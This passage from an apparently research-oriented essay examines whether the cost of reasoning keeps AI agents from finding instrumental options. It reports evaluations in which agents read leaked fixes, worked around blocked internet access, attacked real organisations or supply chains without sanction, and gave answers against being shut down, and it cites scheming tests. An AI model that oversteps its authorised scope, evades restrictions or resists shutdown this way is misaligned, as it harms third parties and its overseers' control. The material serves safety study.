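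The table compares the results with two other methods. In few-shot prompting, the model sees worked examples and receives no further training. STaR, an earlier training method, rewards any reasoning that reaches the right answer, whatever its length. The four familiar subjects, which the training covered, are science, common sense, mathematics and logic. Accuracy is rescaled.

| Model | Method | Accuracy, familiar subjects | Tokens | Accuracy, new subjects | Tokens |
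|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | few-shot prompting | 34.8% | 262 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 27.0% | 151 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | price on reasoning | 50.1% | 171 | 29.5% | 96 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | few-shot prompting | 56.4% | 254 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 40.2% | 154 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | price on reasoning | 63.5% | 146 | 36.4% | 111 |

On familiar subjects, the length penalty shortened reasoning by 23% and 32% compared with STaR, and accuracy rose slightly. On new subjects, the larger model's accuracy fell by nearly four points, although the margins of error overlap.

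It is less clear that the models learned to reason more where reasoning helped. The researchers counted a question as easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% for STaR. The larger model used 36.0% fewer, compared with 35.9% for STaR, so the penalty made it reason less on both kinds of question without making it any better at distinguishing them.

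These models have learned to write less on some kinds of question, but they don't calculate the value of each thought, so they are closer to Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting machine than to a planner that does. What they learned also depends on the reward, which rose only with the probability of the right answer and fell with the length of the chain, so reasoning about anything else lowered it. A model trained this way on such questions might ignore instrumental options even when the gains were large. If the training tasks had rewarded looking for extra resources, the same method could have taught the models to look. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test models that act through software, and they note that the reward for such models would have to include the cost of using tools.

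### What effort settings buy

Many models now have an effort setting that lets users choose how much the model reasons. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe the different ways developers produce these settings in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI penalized its model Kimi K3 in training for exceeding a token budget on each problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with a continuous effort value and a penalty per token, which is close to the λ of rational inattention.

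Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort settings on the same tasks. A planner that rationed its thinking well would think longer on hard tasks at higher settings but still stop early on easy ones. However, on tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For software problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fixed at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest setting tested. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that the model adjusts to each task's difficulty.

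They also let the models choose an effort setting after reading the task description, and found no consistent advantage over choosing at random. Someone who can reliably check the result could do better by starting at the lowest setting and rerunning the task at the highest only after a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest setting. A checked attempt at the lowest setting therefore helped show how much effort a task needed, which the models couldn't predict from the description.

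In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K3 at four settings on customer service, software and general tool-use tasks. Going from low to high effort used 0.99 million more tokens and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to maximum used another 0.80 million, with no measurable improvement. From low to high, 69% of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change, and 27% went to tasks that changed from failure to success. From high to maximum, the shares were 81% and 12%.

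Spending extra tokens on every task can be worthwhile even if it changes the outcome on only a few, as with the earlier check for extra computing power. This may be true of the step from low to high effort. The step from high to maximum effort is harder to justify because the total gain was too small to measure.

Zeng and colleagues also deleted passages from Kimi K3's reasoning while it worked, choosing those that another model judged to be repetition or padding. On SWE-bench Verified they deleted 41% of the reasoning, and the success rate rose from 89.0% to 89.5%. On MCP-Atlas, a test with many unfamiliar tools, they deleted 46%, and the rate fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. When they deleted all the reasoning, the rates fell to 73.0% and 56.0%. Much of the reasoning was therefore useful, but the agent could lose more than 40% of it with little effect, so it was not weighing the benefit of each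 thought against the computation it took.

Switching reasoning off didn't always save money either. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna, another of OpenAI's models, averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much to run without reasoning. Without planning, it had to take more steps. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that Kimi K3 used 1.48 million fewer tokens at low effort than with no reasoning. A little reasoning can therefore be worth far more than it costs, as the theory predicts when a planner has hardly thought at all.

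### Whether more thought brings more options into view

Thinking longer than a task warrants would weaken the deliberation-cost reply if the extra thinking turned up instrumental options a planner would miss if it stopped sooner, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that longer reasoning doesn't improve results by itself. According to the survey, extra computation helps when it produces varied and relevant lines of thought and the system can judge them reliably. Zeng and colleagues found that at higher effort settings, Kimi K3's wasted reasoning generally contained more restatement and fewer *detours*, their word for exploration that seemed reasonable at the time but proved unproductive. Restating a plan doesn't help a planner notice small gains, such as a spare server.

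The best evidence that more thinking uncovers options comes from Sun and colleagues' tests on SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent must fix problems in real programs. In the original version, the program's stored history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort tested. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and cut off most internet access. The agent still tried to look up the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at the highest, but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

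On tasks that it solved at every setting, the agent took about twice as many steps at the highest setting (28.4 compared with 14.7), so it also had more chances to come across the fix. If each step had the same small chance of turning up the fix, doubling the steps would have raised the share of tasks where the agent found it from 16% to about 28%. The actual rise was much larger, which suggests that the extra effort changed what the agent looked for.

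This evidence comes from one model on 44 tasks, with one run at each setting. The shortcut also brought a large gain at the highest effort setting. At low effort, the success rate was 61.4% with the history available and 59.1% without it, while at the highest setting the rates were 77.3% and 59.1%. The deliberation-cost reply does not imply that a planner would overlook an option worth that much, and looking up an answer differs from gathering resources or avoiding shutdown.

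Obstacles may matter as much as the budget. When Zeng and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access, the agents often kept retrying installations or looking for other ways to get the missing resources. This resembles the hedging motive in rational inattention, because a way around a restriction is most useful when the ordinary plan fails.

More reasoning can also lead an agent to put off a step it has already thought of. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes a deception game in which an AI player has to eliminate the other players without being caught. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cut its win rate from 58% to 21% over 24 matches. The model repeatedly planned to delay an attack until there were no witnesses, while the other players got on with their missions. This was an exploratory test of a single model, but it shows why an agent could take fewer steps even as it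 considers more.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a reason to doubt that long reasoning produces steady pursuit of instrumental gains. They ran models many times on the same task and split the errors into bias, the part that recurs in every run, and variance, the part that changes between runs. Their measure of incoherence is

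variance / (bias² + variance).

Hägele and colleagues score a model's incoherence from 0, if it makes the same mistake every time, to 1, if its errors follow no pattern. Across science questions, software tasks and safety questions, incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems that fail at complex tasks to do so inconsistently, with failures that resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

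Raising the reasoning budget on the science questions, however, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The strong association between longer reasoning and incoherence came from natural variation, in which a model reasoned longer on one attempt than on another at the same question. The longer attempt may be one where the model is stuck. Changing the budget is therefore a better way to test the effect of letting models think more, because comparing long and short runs may mix that effect with the effect of being stuck.

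Hägele and colleagues also could measure bias only on tasks with a defined target, and they worry that a badly specified training goal could come to cause most of the errors in more capable models. Inconsistency offers limited protection against one-off steps, because a company may run the same agent thousands of times.

### Options that the prompt names

In the experiment that seems most relevant to instrumental convergence, Gema and colleagues tested whether models say they accept being switched off. They used a question from an existing set, in which the model reads that its developers have a better assistant and have decided to unplug it. The model must choose between "I am okay with that" and "I am not okay with that". As the reasoning budget grew, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's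 o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

With more reasoning, Sonnet 4 wrote more about its apparent reluctance to stop, and often questioned whether the preference was real or simulated. This is a reason to test models at several reasoning lengths, as Gema and colleagues recommend. But the result doesn't test the deliberation-cost reply, because the prompt gave the model two sentences to choose between, and neither choice affected anything it was trying to achieve. The model didn't have to work out that shutdown might interfere with some goal, or think of a way to prevent it.

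A prompt that names an option removes the need to search for it, which is the part of deliberation costs that matters most for unfound gains, though the model may still have to evaluate the option. Whether the model takes the option therefore doesn't show whether it would have searched for it. Similarly, if a letter told you that a billion-dollar cheque hidden in the tax law was yours, whether you collected it wouldn't show whether you would have read ten thousand pages to find it.

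Language models may be especially sensitive to having an option mentioned to them. In Gema and colleagues' counting test, the models tried to use everything in the prompt, including irrelevant statements. Mentioning spare servers could therefore make a model consider them on tasks where it would never otherwise have thought of them. Tests that name the options are still useful for measuring a model's *disposition*, meaning what it tends to do once it is aware of an option.

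### Unrequested steps in the 2026 evaluations

Open-ended tasks come closer to testing the reply, because the agent has a goal and must work out how to reach it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on hacking challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In one set of these challenges, five models used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The rates for three successive OpenAI models were 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%, so they did not rise steadily with newer models.

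In another challenge, UK AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but gave no rules for using the open internet. UK AISI had also disabled the OpenAI model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse.

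On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. According to IT Brief UK, the institute explained that the agent was persistently pursuing its assigned objective.

That is instrumental behaviour in the sense used here, since the attack was a means to a goal that someone else had set. But a higher rate in a newer model doesn't show that cheaper thinking brought the option into view. The share of runs with a completed attack is the product of three quantities:

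P(considers it) × P(tries it, once considered) × P(succeeds, once tried).

Suppose an older and a newer model both try an attack in 30% of runs. If the older one succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the newer one in 90%, completed attacks rise from 6% to 27% of runs, even though both models consider the same options and are equally willing to attack. The same rise could occur if the newer model were equally skilled but more willing to attack, or if it were equally skilled and willing but considered more options. Successive models also differ in their training, so the rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

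Evidence from other tasks points the other way. OpenAI's system card (safety report) for Astra describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

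Deliberation costs can explain the difference between the two settings. An agent in a hacking challenge is already searching for ways into computer systems, so considering an attack on a neighbouring system takes little extra thought. It may also gain a great deal from the attack if the intended route is blocked. The deliberation-cost reply is least reassuring in those conditions. An agent tidying up a spreadsheet would need more thought to come up with such an attack and would gain less from it, so rates from hacking tests are little evidence of what it would overlook.

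When agents exchange messages, the number that misbehave can also be a poor guide to how many would have thought of the misbehavior independently. If one agent in a group of a hundred thinks of an attack and describes it to the others, sixty might join in even though only one had to think of it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary the penalty for thinking and count how often an agent considers acquiring resources or protecting itself from interruption. Sun and colleagues' study is the closest. Researchers could extend its design by giving an agent ordinary work in an environment that contains an instrumental option the instructions never mention, such as an unused allowance of computing time. They would then change the effort setting or, better, deduct points from the agent's score for each token it uses. Inkling may be a suitable model because it was trained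 with a penalty for using tokens.

Each run would have one of three results: the agent never considers the option, considers and rejects it, or takes it. If researchers recorded only whether the agent took the option, they could not tell an agent that overlooked the gain from one that declined it. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for covert misbehaviour by AI agents, similarly distinguishes how readily agents scheme from how capable they are of it. It also examines whether agents that reason about scheming go on to do it, and whether agents scheme without such reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore an incomplete record of what an agent considered, and it is often unavailable. Of the six models that Zeng and colleagues compared, only Kimi K3 exposed its reasoning in full. Researchers would also need to record what the agent looked at, for example whether it opened the page that shows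 the unused allowance.

The theory makes predictions that a fixed disposition does not.

| Change to the experiment | If the agent rations its thinking | If a fixed disposition governs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning costs ten times as much | considers the option less often | little change |
| The gain is ten times larger | considers it more often | little change |
| Both the cost and the gain are ten times larger | no change | little change |
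| The prompt describes the option and its gain | takes it much more often | takes it or refuses it whatever the price |

The third row, combined with the first two, is the most demanding test of rationing, because only the ratio of the gain to the cost should matter to an agent that rations its thinking. The last row measures how much the cost of discovery held the agent back. If an agent takes an option in 2% of runs when the prompt doesn't mention it and in 60% when the prompt describes it, most of its restraint came from not having found the option.

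The experiment would need many runs, because agents may rarely consider small instrumental gains. If an agent considers an option 1% of the time, 44 runs have only a 36% chance of including at least one case. To detect a rise from 1% to 3% reliably, the researchers would need roughly 770 runs at each setting. They should also cap the number of actions, because an agent with a larger budget usually takes more steps and might find the option by chance, without thinking any harder.

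Researchers can test this without giving the agent a dangerous option. They can offer it an allowance that its owner has already approved and a prohibited one that is equally easy to find and equally valuable. They can block and log attempts to use the prohibited one, as Sun and colleagues did with online lookups. If the agent uses only the approved allowance, deliberation costs can't explain its choice.
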